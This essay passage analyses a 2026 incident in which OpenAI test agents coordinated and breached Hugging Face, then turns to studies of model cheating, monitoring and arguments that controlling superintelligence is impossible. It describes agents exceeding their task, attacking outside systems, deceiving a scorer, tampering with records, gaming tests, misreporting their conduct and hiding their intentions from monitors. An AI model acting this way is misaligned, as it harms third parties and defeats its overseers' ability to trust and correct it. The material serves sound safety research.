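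The breach began early on July 11, when one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's internal systems and hundreds of others left what they were doing to help. Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. By then the agents had run code on 41 of the company's server instances and downloaded four private code repositories.

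On July 16 Hugging Face, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents and said that it did not know which model powered them. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. On July 19 a monitoring tool at OpenAI alerted staff to unusual activity on the company's internal systems. A day later, staff compared their findings with Hugging Face's evidence and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same agents. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

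### Passing answers and a check that did not exist

OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could exploit a given flaw, and its proxy was whether an agent submitted the right flag. Agents were told to use only the flaw named in the task and that any other route would count as a failure.

Many of the tasks could not be solved by permitted means. ExploitGym's developers had not planned this, but they estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets were impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever answered 198 of the tasks (22 per cent) correctly. That share is lower than the developers' estimate, so either the estimate is too high or models reached some of the correct answers by other means.

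The 198 unsolved tasks accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The formula U = V + E helps explain why. An impossible task offers no true value, so any high score on it must come entirely from error. An agent can either give up or cheat, and OpenAI had trained its research model not to give up. The longer OpenAI allowed agents to reason, the more likely they were to join the message board.

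Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out a general way to produce the flag for any task. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have achieved a perfect score by submitting these flags. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred that a second check, which OpenAI had never put in place, would examine the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw.

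The agents spent several days trying to satisfy a check they had imagined. They tried to swap the software they were supposed to attack for an easier version, disguise the record of what they had done, and interfere with the scoring. By July 13 they had found no general way past the check. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes METR and Redwood as saying of the agents that "nearly all of their effort went into a different problem", meaning convincing the scorer that the agents had obtained the flag legitimately.

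The attack on Hugging Face was part of this work.

We know this mainly from the agents' written reasoning. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in learning how the scorer worked, and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. About 60 were motivated mainly by learning about the scorer, and about 30 by finding solutions or records. An AI system sorted the agents this way, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to inspect the sorting closely.

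Their account revises the first explanation. In July, OpenAI said that the models had broken in to obtain the test's solutions, and its August report still describes them as looking for solutions online. The agents did want solutions, but they also wanted a scorer's approval and did not expect a correct flag to earn it. That is why they attacked Hugging Face two days after July 9, by which time they already had answers. The difference matters for the argument from proxies, because an agent that wants only an answer can stop once it has one.

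A check on method would have been a better proxy than the flag alone, since it would have exposed flags that the agents obtained without exploiting anything. But the agents expected a stricter check, and their response to it did far more harm than handing in such flags would have done. Strict checks are still worthwhile, because without one OpenAI would have badly overestimated its models' skill. But the case suggests that closing a loophole can push a persistent agent towards a more damaging one, at least when there is no honest way to pass the task.

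### What training had rewarded

Some agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, so that others could learn how the scoring worked. A simple desire for a high score does not explain this behavior. One agent with plenty of time left reasoned that its own chances were probably near zero and that sacrificing itself was "rational". Others wrote about helping their "peers" or the "collective".

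This resembles the gap MIRI stresses between what developers reward and what a system ends up pursuing. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes the habit spread to channels it had not approved. When the company searched the records of one training run that contributed to the research model, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as training went on.

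Cheating also rose during training, and OpenAI gives examples. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original and copied it. Another had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a website that offered no way to set the time. It took control of the underlying system and changed the time. Both agents received a reward, so training reinforced the behaviour that had produced the score.

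OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. But OpenAI had trained the models to be persistent, and some impossible tasks are hard to avoid when training involves a vast number of tasks. A second incident that month also makes the combination look less unusual. Between July 25 and 28, agents that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

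In some of those runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. In others, the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended but broke the rules anyway. Impossible tasks therefore make cheating more likely, but agents would still sometimes cheat without them.

### Whether OpenAI failed to look or failed to understand

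In most respects, the record points to a simpler failure than the one in the argument from understanding, where people lose control because they cannot understand the agents. The agents often stated in plain language that they were acting outside their task, so people did not need to read the network's inner workings to see that something was wrong. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", but that the task was impossible and its peers were taking part, so "We should continue."

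But hardly anyone was reading the agents' written reasoning, because OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal coding work and much less on research runs such as this one. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring and says the new system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI built the system after the incident and then tested it on the same incident. OpenAI also gives no figure for false alarms, which matter a lot if staff have to respond to every alert.

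An alert also has to lead to action. The staff who investigated on June 27 found the message board but let the run continue. A week later, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still did not appreciate what it meant. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Nobody had read the reasoning, but staff did see the message board and misjudged it. Oversight therefore failed Manheim and Homewood's condition that the overseer must be able to recognise a failure. To address this, OpenAI now tells staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

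OpenAI's staff lacked one of the four kinds of understanding, the ability to predict. They did not expect agents in separate environments to find each other and organise. Hugging Face regained control with very little understanding of any kind. It detected the intrusion, cut off access and rebuilt the affected machines without knowing whose model had broken in.

OpenAI also points to the safeguards it had switched off. In its preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that surround its public products reduced the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results suggest that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting, but they are less reassuring for a large group of agents. The same reduction would have left up to seven of the 700 attackers,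 and a single agent found the original way in. Seven agents would have had far less help from one another, so the attack might still have failed, but the reduction would not have guaranteed that.

OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards because it wanted to measure the most that its models could do. In such a test, containment and monitoring have to prevent the harm that refusals help prevent in a public product.

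The incident would have been easier to notice than it was to explain afterwards. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. They describe these AI analysts as "often-unreliable". One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive.

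Wijk and colleagues found no case of an analyst lying, but were not confident they would have noticed one. At least 7 per cent of the records also contained small changes the agents had made as experiments. The count of messages is fairly reliable because it depends little on interpretation. The figures for motives are much less reliable. The passages of reasoning the investigators quote are good evidence that such reasoning occurred, but not of how common it was.

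Hugging Face's staff also used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, and estimated that this took hours instead of days. So people could still explain what had happened, but at this scale they had to trust systems much like the ones they were investigating.

The incident provides little evidence about AI systems that hide their aims from people. The agents put great effort into deceiving an automated scorer, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to avoid detection by humans. No agent reported the attack, though a search of all the records found between three and six that considered alerting people. Better monitoring would probably have worked in July because the agents wrote down what they were doing. A more careful system might not do so.

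### How often models cheat

AISI's 2026 study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, measures how often models cheat, whereas a single incident shows only that they can. It defines cheating as an action outside a task's scope, or against its rules, that reaches the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. The researchers tested models on hacking tasks in which the goal was again to find a flag. They used an AI monitor to search each record for cheating and compared its results with cases that people had identified by hand. Because the monitor misses some cases, the resulting rates are lower bounds.

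Every model tried to cheat some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, some attacked computers that were not part of the test, and some probed the testing software for the answer. In one test that a mistake had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert.

The researchers found no clear relationship between a model's capability and its cheating. They conclude that cheating depends substantially on how developers train the model, not on capability alone.

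This is evidence against the simple claim that smarter systems game their tests more. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, too, a larger language model did not exploit its proxy noticeably harder than a smaller one. But a flat rate could hide a rising tendency to cheat. A more capable model solves more of a fixed set of tests honestly, so it has less need to cheat, and it may cheat in ways that the monitor is more likely to miss. The rate also counts a web search for the answer and an attack on another company as one attempt each. The theory in Arbital's article predicts that stronger systems will find rarer and larger loopholes, which could be true even if they cheat no more often. The July incident fits that prediction, but one incident cannot establish a trend.

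For the 2025 benchmark *ImpossibleBench*, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues altered the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so that every model, however capable, had to cheat to pass. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks in one version, and stronger models generally cheated more. The two studies used different tasks and models, so they don't strictly conflict. One would expect both results if capable models cheat less on ordinary tests partly because they have less need to.

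How often models cheat also depends heavily on the setting. In METR's 2025 tests, OpenAI's o3 model cheated in about 30 per cent of attempts at one set of AI research tasks, where it could see how the scoring worked. On a broader set of software tasks, it cheated in under 1 per cent of attempts.

By 2026, cheating had become common enough to spoil a measurement of capability. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

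| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. With cheating counted as failure, the model is about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. So the model with the highest detected rate of cheating was not the most capable by that measure, which fits AISI's finding. But researchers cannot reliably plot cheating against capability to look for a trend if a model's measured capability can vary more than twentyfold, as it does in the table, depending on how they count cheating.

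### Asking the model

The simplest way to detect cheating is to ask the model, but its answers are unreliable. When AISI's researchers asked, the models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often they acknowledged the action but said it was permitted. AISI allows that they may have genuinely misunderstood the rules. In that case they were not lying, but they were still poor judges of their own conduct.

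The models' written reasoning did not settle the matter either. The models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. This limits what OpenAI's hindsight test can show, because a monitor that reads reasoning would have worked well on the July agents, which were explicit about their deceptions, but would do worse on models that cheat without comment. AISI combines an AI monitor with people who read the records, which slows its work.

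### Training the cheating away

Developers have tried to train models not to cheat. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, yet cheating rose over the training runs behind the July incident. Preventing it is difficult partly because cheating is hard to distinguish from the shortcuts that developers often want a capable agent to find. An agent searching for a clever method can also find the answer on a public website.

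OpenAI now plans to add reward models that penalise unsafe behaviour, train its models to be more honest about their actions, and set thresholds at which it will intervene during training. These measures may well reduce cheating, but the added reward models are themselves proxies. When OpenAI researchers heavily penalised a model in 2025 for reasoning openly about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

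Partly for this reason, METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. It thought OpenAI's ability to detect this behaviour suggested that the company would also detect worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR credited OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use and its practice of not training against written reasoning. It published this assessment on June 26, the day agents gained administrator rights inside OpenAI. The following weeks weakened the argument, because even effective monitoring gives no protection where a company doesn't apply it.

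METR also warned that it could become more worried if future models were caught cheating much less. The drop could mean that training had worked, or that models had learned to evade the monitors. METR says outsiders cannot tell which by testing a model before its release, because finding out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

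## The claim that control of superintelligence is provably impossible

Better monitoring would probably have caught OpenAI's agents sooner, but Yampolskiy argues that no such improvement could be enough for a superintelligence, because full control of one is impossible in principle. He defines the control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence", and considers the hardest version, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Although people can fully check and control a program that plays tic-tac-toe, he concludes that they can hope only to make advanced AI safer, never completely safe.

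The case starts from Yampolskiy's claim that control requires explanation, prediction and verification.

### Explaining, predicting and verifying

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, defines two limits on explanation:

- **Unexplainability** is the impossibility of explaining certain decisions of an intelligent system in a way that is both 100 per cent accurate and comprehensible.
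- **Incomprehensibility** is the impossibility, for any human, of completely understanding a 100 per cent accurate explanation of certain decisions.

Suppose a bank's neural network decides a mortgage application using a hundred facts about the applicant. A full explanation would list all hundred facts and the network's weights, and would be useless to the applicant. An explanation that named only the two most important facts would leave out 98 others that also affected the decision.

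Yampolskiy generalises this with an argument from data compression. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. A decision and the model behind it can be encoded as such a string. Some decisions will therefore have no complete explanation simpler than the model itself.

The counting is correct, but an explanation can be exactly true without being complete. The bank could tell the applicant that the network would have approved the loan if their income had been $5,000 higher. Anyone with access to the network can confirm this by running it again with the higher income. Yampolskiy also gives the example of a chess program that explains a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. This proves the move was good but leaves out how the program found it. Such explanations are much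 harder to find in medicine or politics, where nothing proves a decision right the way checkmate does.

The argument for incomprehensibility is that some explanations will be too long or too difficult for anyone to understand. Yampolskiy expects a barrier at concepts that would require an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever tested that high. IQ is a poor measure of what people can understand, because it ranks them against each other, and because they come to understand hard ideas in stages, with notes and colleagues. Still, it is very plausible that a superintelligence will have good reasons that no human can follow. People would then have to rely on checking its results.

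Yampolskiy and the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt argue that people could foresee a superintelligence's specific actions only if they were as intelligent as it is. They are probably right, but control mostly requires predicting what a system will not do. A passenger who knows that a plane has too little fuel to cross the Atlantic can predict that it won't cross without predicting anything else about the flight.

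They point out that verification gives people only probabilistic confidence, even in mathematicians' proofs and engineers' software. This also applies to proofs that control is impossible.

### Four kinds of control and one impossible order

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does |
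|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Does not wait for an order, and stops at a gym because the passenger could use a workout |

The further down the table, the more the car's judgement replaces the passenger's. Yampolskiy argues that every option sacrifices some safety or some control, so humanity is "either protected or respected, but not both".

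The argument against explicit control rests on a paradoxical order, "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. Yampolskiy compares this to Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements that can be neither proved nor refuted within it.

The paradox shows that no agent can obey every order that someone could put into words. But a soldier can't obey "Disobey!" either, and the army still controls the soldier. The problem is the order itself, which describes nothing that anyone could want done. Similarly, Gödel's theorem doesn't stop people from proving ordinary facts of arithmetic, such as that 7 is prime. The order to stop the car does not refer to itself, so the paradox is no reason to expect the car to disobey it.

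Yampolskiy argues against delegated control by criticizing Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. He objects that these improved people would not be us and that their wishes might conflict with ours. This is a reasonable objection to one proposal, but it does not prove that every such proposal would fail.

Yampolskiy treats implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control. But such a compromise can be very good. A car that takes 20 seconds to reach the shoulder when told to stop gives the passenger slightly less control and makes the stop much safer. If it heads for a rest stop by mistake, the passenger can correct it. The fact that every option involves a trade-off doesn't settle the serious question of whether people could still correct a superintelligence.

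Yampolskiy also warns that the people in control may give malicious orders. This is a real danger, but it arises only when the AI obeys them.

### The halting-problem proof

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) presents a theorem based on Alan Turing's proof in the 1930s that no program can solve the halting problem.

Some computer programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts up from 1 and stops at 100 will finish, but one that counts up from 1 until it reaches a negative number never will. The halting problem is to find a single method that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will stop. Running the program is not enough, because one that is still going after a year might stop the next day.

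No such method exists, because a perfect halting-checker would lead to a contradiction. If somebody had one, they could use it to write a contrary program. This program would take the text of any program, run the checker to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and then do the opposite. It would run forever if the checker output yes, and stop if the checker output no. If the contrary program were given its own text, the checker's output about it would therefore be wrong, so the checker could not be perfect.

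Alfonseca and colleagues turn this into a result about harm:

1. Suppose there is a perfect harm-checker, which takes any program and any input and always answers correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Build a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then runs a routine that harms people.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful routine only if T stops. It therefore harms people if T stops on I, and otherwise does not.
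4. Ask the harm-checker about HaltHarm. Its answer reveals whether T stops.
5. The harm-checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. So there is no perfect harm-checker.

For example, T could search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. HaltHarm would harm people only if the conjecture is false, so the harm-checker could not judge this very short program without settling a famous question in mathematics.

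Alfonseca and colleagues get from programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that it must be able to run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world, and that its language includes some operation that harms people. They count it as containable only if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. That would take a perfect harm-checker, so they conclude that containment is impossible.

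They add that Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No general method can determine whether a program is superintelligent either, so people might not know when one existed.

### What the theorem leaves open

The proof is valid, but less follows from it than the paper's title suggests. A month later, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge explained why in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The theorem concerns a method for judging every program, CSER argued, whereas developers need to judge particular ones. No method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable.

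Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They replied that engineers verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but that a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose programming language and take in the whole state of the world. This reply is inadequate, because someone could write the "I am not dangerous" program in the same language. A system that can run any program also isn't necessarily liable to run any program, just as a person with pencil and paper can carry out the steps of any program but chooses which ones. CSER suggests engineering an AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs, but accepts that its behaviour may still be very hard to predict in practice.

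The definition of containment also excludes an obvious precaution, which is to block every program that the checker cannot show to be harmless. Such an overcautious checker is possible, and many programming tools already work this way. They reject any program they can't show to be free of a certain type of error, including some that would have run correctly. The drawback is that people lose the use of some harmless programs, and a checker that blocked everything would be completely safe but useless. The theorem does not determine how much useful work a cautious checker would let through.

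People can also prevent some harm without predicting it. A guard could run HaltHarm and stop it when it reached the harmful routine, without knowing beforehand whether it ever would. This works because the routine in the proof is labelled as harmful, whereas real harms are not labelled and a request to a laboratory may look innocent to everyone who reads it. The practical difficulty is therefore recognising harm in time, which has little to do with the halting problem. A superintelligence could make this much harder by doing things whose consequences people cannot follow.

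The distinction between all cases and particular ones also weakens Yampolskiy's broader argument that a problem is unsolvable if solving it requires solving an unsolvable sub-problem. He collects candidates from many fields, including a theorem that a good regulator must be a model of what it regulates. The inference is valid, but it applies only where control requires solving the sub-problem in every case, whereas airlines, for example, can check an autopilot without solving the halting problem.

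### Building only what people can check

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, which they define as always producing outputs that satisfy a given test. They argue that developers should instead build systems that have this property from the start. If a finite set of parts and ways of combining them provably preserve the property, developers can use them to build infinitely many systems that all have it.

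Their other requirement is that the system always stops. In principle, developers can then try every input and check every output, but in practice this is feasible only for the smallest systems. An input of just 100 binary digits has about 10^30 possible values, and checking a billion of them a second would take about 40 trillion years.

Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter. A judge program checks each output before it leaves the system and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. This guarantees that every output released passes the judge, whatever the system inside is like, and it doesn't require understanding that system.

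But the guarantee is only as reliable as the program that judges the outputs. Melo and colleagues assume that somebody has already encoded human values in this program, and they acknowledge that doing so is the main difficulty. The program is a proxy for those values, so a system that optimises hard against it will tend to find outputs that the program wrongly accepts. The guarantee also covers only single outputs, whereas an agent acts in a loop, and a series of acceptable steps can have an unacceptable result. Melo and colleagues propose a limit on the number of steps, which ensures that the agent stops, but the agent could still do harm before then.

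*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) replies directly to Melo and colleagues. People can in principle check an AI that is restricted to a finite machine, but a theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot rules out a general method for certifying a safety property across all finite machines. This matters if an AI rewrites itself, because people cannot know beforehand which machine it will become. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can always determine whether a safety property will survive a system's next change to itself. A safety certificate can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped evolving, and Gumbau Mezquita classes such a system as narrow.

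This result addresses the hard case Yampolskiy had in mind, and it shows that a certificate for one version of a system is not automatically valid for later versions. But developers can check each new version before they run it, or allow only changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita describes such measures as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness, but the size of the sacrifice is again left open. The conclusion also depends on defining a general AI as one that can modify itself without limit. A system could greatly outperform the best humans in nearly every domain, and so count as a superintelligence, without being allowed to rewrite itself freely.

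In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider describes a related obstacle. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that the results will be good, and it must design a more powerful successor that follows the same rule. To trust the successor, the first AI would have to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system cannot in general prove that its own proofs are sound, let alone those of a stronger system. This rules out a proof that the successor's reasoning is always right, but not a proof of a narrower claim, such as that its code never opens a network connection.

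### Accepting some error, and the cost of checking

These theorems concern perfect methods, so an obvious response is to accept a small error rate. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) tries to rule out this response, and presents a proof that verifying safety is coNP-complete even if some error is allowed. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that certifying alignment over all possible inputs is undecidable for systems that can run any program, and NP-hard even for feedforward networks, in which information passes from input to output without loops. No known method solves every case of a coNP-complete or NP-hard problem quickly.

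A proof that a problem is NP-hard concerns methods that must work in every case. Finding the shortest route through a list of addresses is also NP-hard, yet delivery companies plan good routes every day. Großmann (2026) surveys the recent results in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* and concedes that they do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify. Großmann defends worst-case analysis as the right tool for judging general guarantees, which must hold in rare cases too. That is fair, but the results then count only against general guarantees, not against well-tested systems with a limited job.

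*The Alignment Trap* also proves that safe policies are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible policies. This would matter if developers picked policies at random. People easily write meaningful English sentences, which are also a vanishingly small fraction of all strings of letters.

Großmann discusses Guaranteed Safe AI, a programme that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024 and that would accept limited guarantees. It combines a model of the world, a statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that bounds the risk. Großmann objects that the guarantee holds only if the model of the world is accurate enough, which is a strong assumption in an open and changing environment. A proof that a bridge is safe also depends on a model, but engineers can base their model of the wind on many measurements, while there are none of how a society reacts to a superintelligence.

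### The argument that no possible world contains human control

Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, tries to reach the conclusion without computer science. In a shortened form, the argument is:

1. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human.
2. To control it, a human must limit what it can do.
3. Anyone who limits what a superintelligence can do must be at least as intelligent as it is.
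4. A human who controlled a superintelligence would therefore be at least as intelligent as it, which contradicts the definition.

If this claim is right, no possible world contains a superintelligence that humans control, just as none contains a married bachelor.

The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that only an equal or superior intelligence can limit a superintelligence. Rudnick admits that the same claim fails for other minds. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps*, for example, is less intelligent than an ant, but it takes over the ant's muscles and makes it bite into a leaf high on a plant. Rudnick therefore restricts the claim to superintelligence, and says that the true reason superintelligence should be different is unknown.

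In support, Rudnick compares control to a game of chess against the program AlphaZero. No human can win a fair game, though one might win with days to think about each move, or with help from a stronger computer. Rudnick adds that the only rules in the real world are the laws of physics. But those laws allow both the extra time and the stronger computer. The people who build a superintelligence also move first, since they choose its training, its hardware and what it is connected to. The analogy therefore doesn't show that control is impossible, though these advantages may still not be enough.

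Rudnick considers the objection that developers could give an AI a goal before it becomes superintelligent. The AI might then keep the goal, because changing it would be bad by the AI's present standards. Yudkowsky and Bostrom give the example of Gandhi, who would not press a button that made him want to kill people. A superintelligence might also consent to a limit. Rudnick replies that neither would be *significant* control, which requires a limit that would not exist without human intervention and that lasts as long as the system does. The speed of light doesn't qualify, because it would limit the AI without any human intervention. A goal might not last as long as the system, because a cosmic ray could change it by altering the AI's memory.

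The cosmic ray example shows that the goal might not last, but the argument works only if the goal cannot last. In some possible world, no such accident happens, the limit stays in place, and humans have significant control by Rudnick's definition. Rudnick could demand a guarantee that the limit will last. But Rudnick thinks that a controller more intelligent than the superintelligence could succeed, and a cosmic ray could defeat that controller too.

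### Perfect safety and acceptable risk

Most of these arguments set a standard that no engineered system meets. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, and people use their phones anyway. They also concede that the best case in practice is an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. If the rate could be made as small as people liked, hardly anyone would call the machine uncontrollable.

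Yampolskiy answers that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where humanity's existence is at stake. Großmann argues that even rare failures can matter because a system may act millions of times, one failure can spread to many other systems, and competition may favour less aligned behaviour. If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of going badly wrong, a system that makes a million independent decisions a day has a 63 per cent chance of at least one such failure each day. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly argues that the 0.1 per cent of test cases a system fails are more informative than its score of 99.9 per cent.

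This is a much better argument than the paradoxes, but it doesn't make disaster certain. A constant 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year adds up to about 95 per cent over three centuries. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total never reaches 2 per cent. The argument also assumes that a single failure is enough to cause catastrophe, which is true only of failures that people do not catch or cannot reverse. People catch most failures of a widely used system and can reverse them.

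The harder problem is measuring the risk. After a million trials without a failure, people could be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about three in a million. Showing that it is below one in a billion would take about three billion such trials. The trials would also have to resemble real use, and Großmann cites a 2026 experiment in which models trained on descriptions of safety tests refused harmful requests more often on such tests. A superintelligence that recognised a test could make the results worthless. So people might have a superintelligence that is safe enough and be unable to show it. That is a strong reason for caution, but the problem is with the evidence people could gather, which better methods might improve.

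Yampolskiy and Hunt consider probabilistic confidence unacceptable when the stakes are this high, and want companies to bear the burden of proving that their products are safe. Putting that burden on companies is reasonable and does not depend on any impossibility theorem. Drug regulators already make companies show that a medicine is safe enough, without asking for certainty. A demand for certainty would also rule out the ban that Yampolskiy favours, because nobody could be certain that everyone would obey it.

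Yudkowsky, who is very pessimistic about AI, has warned against declaring the problem unsolvable, and Yampolskiy quotes the warning at length. Yudkowsky argues that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, and "It only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier." People once made similar claims about heavier-than-air flight. Yudkowsky also distinguishes "impossible" in the sense that somebody has proved it from stated assumptions from "impossible" in the sense of "I can't see any way to do that."

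Yampolskiy claims that controlling superintelligence is provably impossible. The proofs establish that no method can judge every program and that no agent can obey every order. For the most important claim, that people cannot keep any superintelligence within acceptable limits, there is so far no proof, only the weaker kind of impossibility. A proof would be valuable. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes, observed that it would make it easier for everyone to agree not to build dangerous systems.

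Haider accepts most of Yampolskiy's premises but draws a more practical conclusion. Haider defines complete control as fully predicting an AI's actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario, and argues that this is unattainable. On this view, people should stop pursuing it and spend the money, time and computing power on managing risk, by monitoring systems as they run, having humans review decisions, and detecting departures from expected behaviour before they escalate. Großmann also treats safety as a continuing process, and wants institutions to become more resilient because some failures will get through. People handle most dangerous technologies this way, but with a superintelligence it can work only if they notice a failure while they can still correct it.

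## Whether a controller must have a model of what it controls

One of the results Yampolskiy cites comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, and is the closest thing to a theorem behind the claim that people cannot control what they do not understand. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that anyone who regulates a system well must have a model of it. They wrote that people had until then regarded a model as possibly helpful but possibly a waste of time. If the proof establishes what the title states, the main premise of the argument from understanding has been proved mathematically.

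### What Conant and Ashby proved

In their setting, the system produces events, S, that the regulator does not choose, such as the weather around a house. The regulator responds with events of its own, R, such as turning on a heater. Together, S and R determine the outcome, Z, such as the temperature indoors.

Conant and Ashby define successful regulation as keeping the outcome as constant as possible. They measure this by the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), which is 0 bits if the outcome is always the same, 1 bit if there are two equally likely outcomes, and 2 bits if there are four.

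Suppose cold, mild and hot weather are equally likely, and a thermostat has four settings. On "full", the heater warms the room to 35 °C, where a safety switch holds it.

| Weather | Cool | Off | Heat | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 6 °C | 13 °C | 20 °C | 35 °C |
| Mild | 13 °C | 20 °C | 27 °C | 35 °C |
| Hot | 20 °C | 27 °C | 34 °C | 35 °C |

A thermostat that heats in cold weather, stays off in mild weather and cools in hot weather keeps the room at 20 °C every day, so the entropy is 0. If it tossed a coin between "off" and "heat" on mild days, the room would be at 20 °C five days in six and at 27 °C on the sixth, and the entropy would be 0.65 bits. The proof generalises from cases like this:

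1. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes.
2. It could always choose the response whose outcome is more common overall. That would make the outcomes less evenly spread and so lower the entropy.
3. The regulator was therefore not optimal. An optimal one always gets the same outcome from the same event.
4. If several responses lead to that outcome, choosing among them at random gains nothing, so the simplest optimal regulator always uses the same one.
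5. The response of the simplest optimal regulator is therefore a function of the system's event: R = h(S).

Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model of the system because this function h exists. For the thermostat, h is a list with three entries: heat when it is cold, stay off when it is mild, and cool when it is hot.

### Why the title claims more than the proof gives

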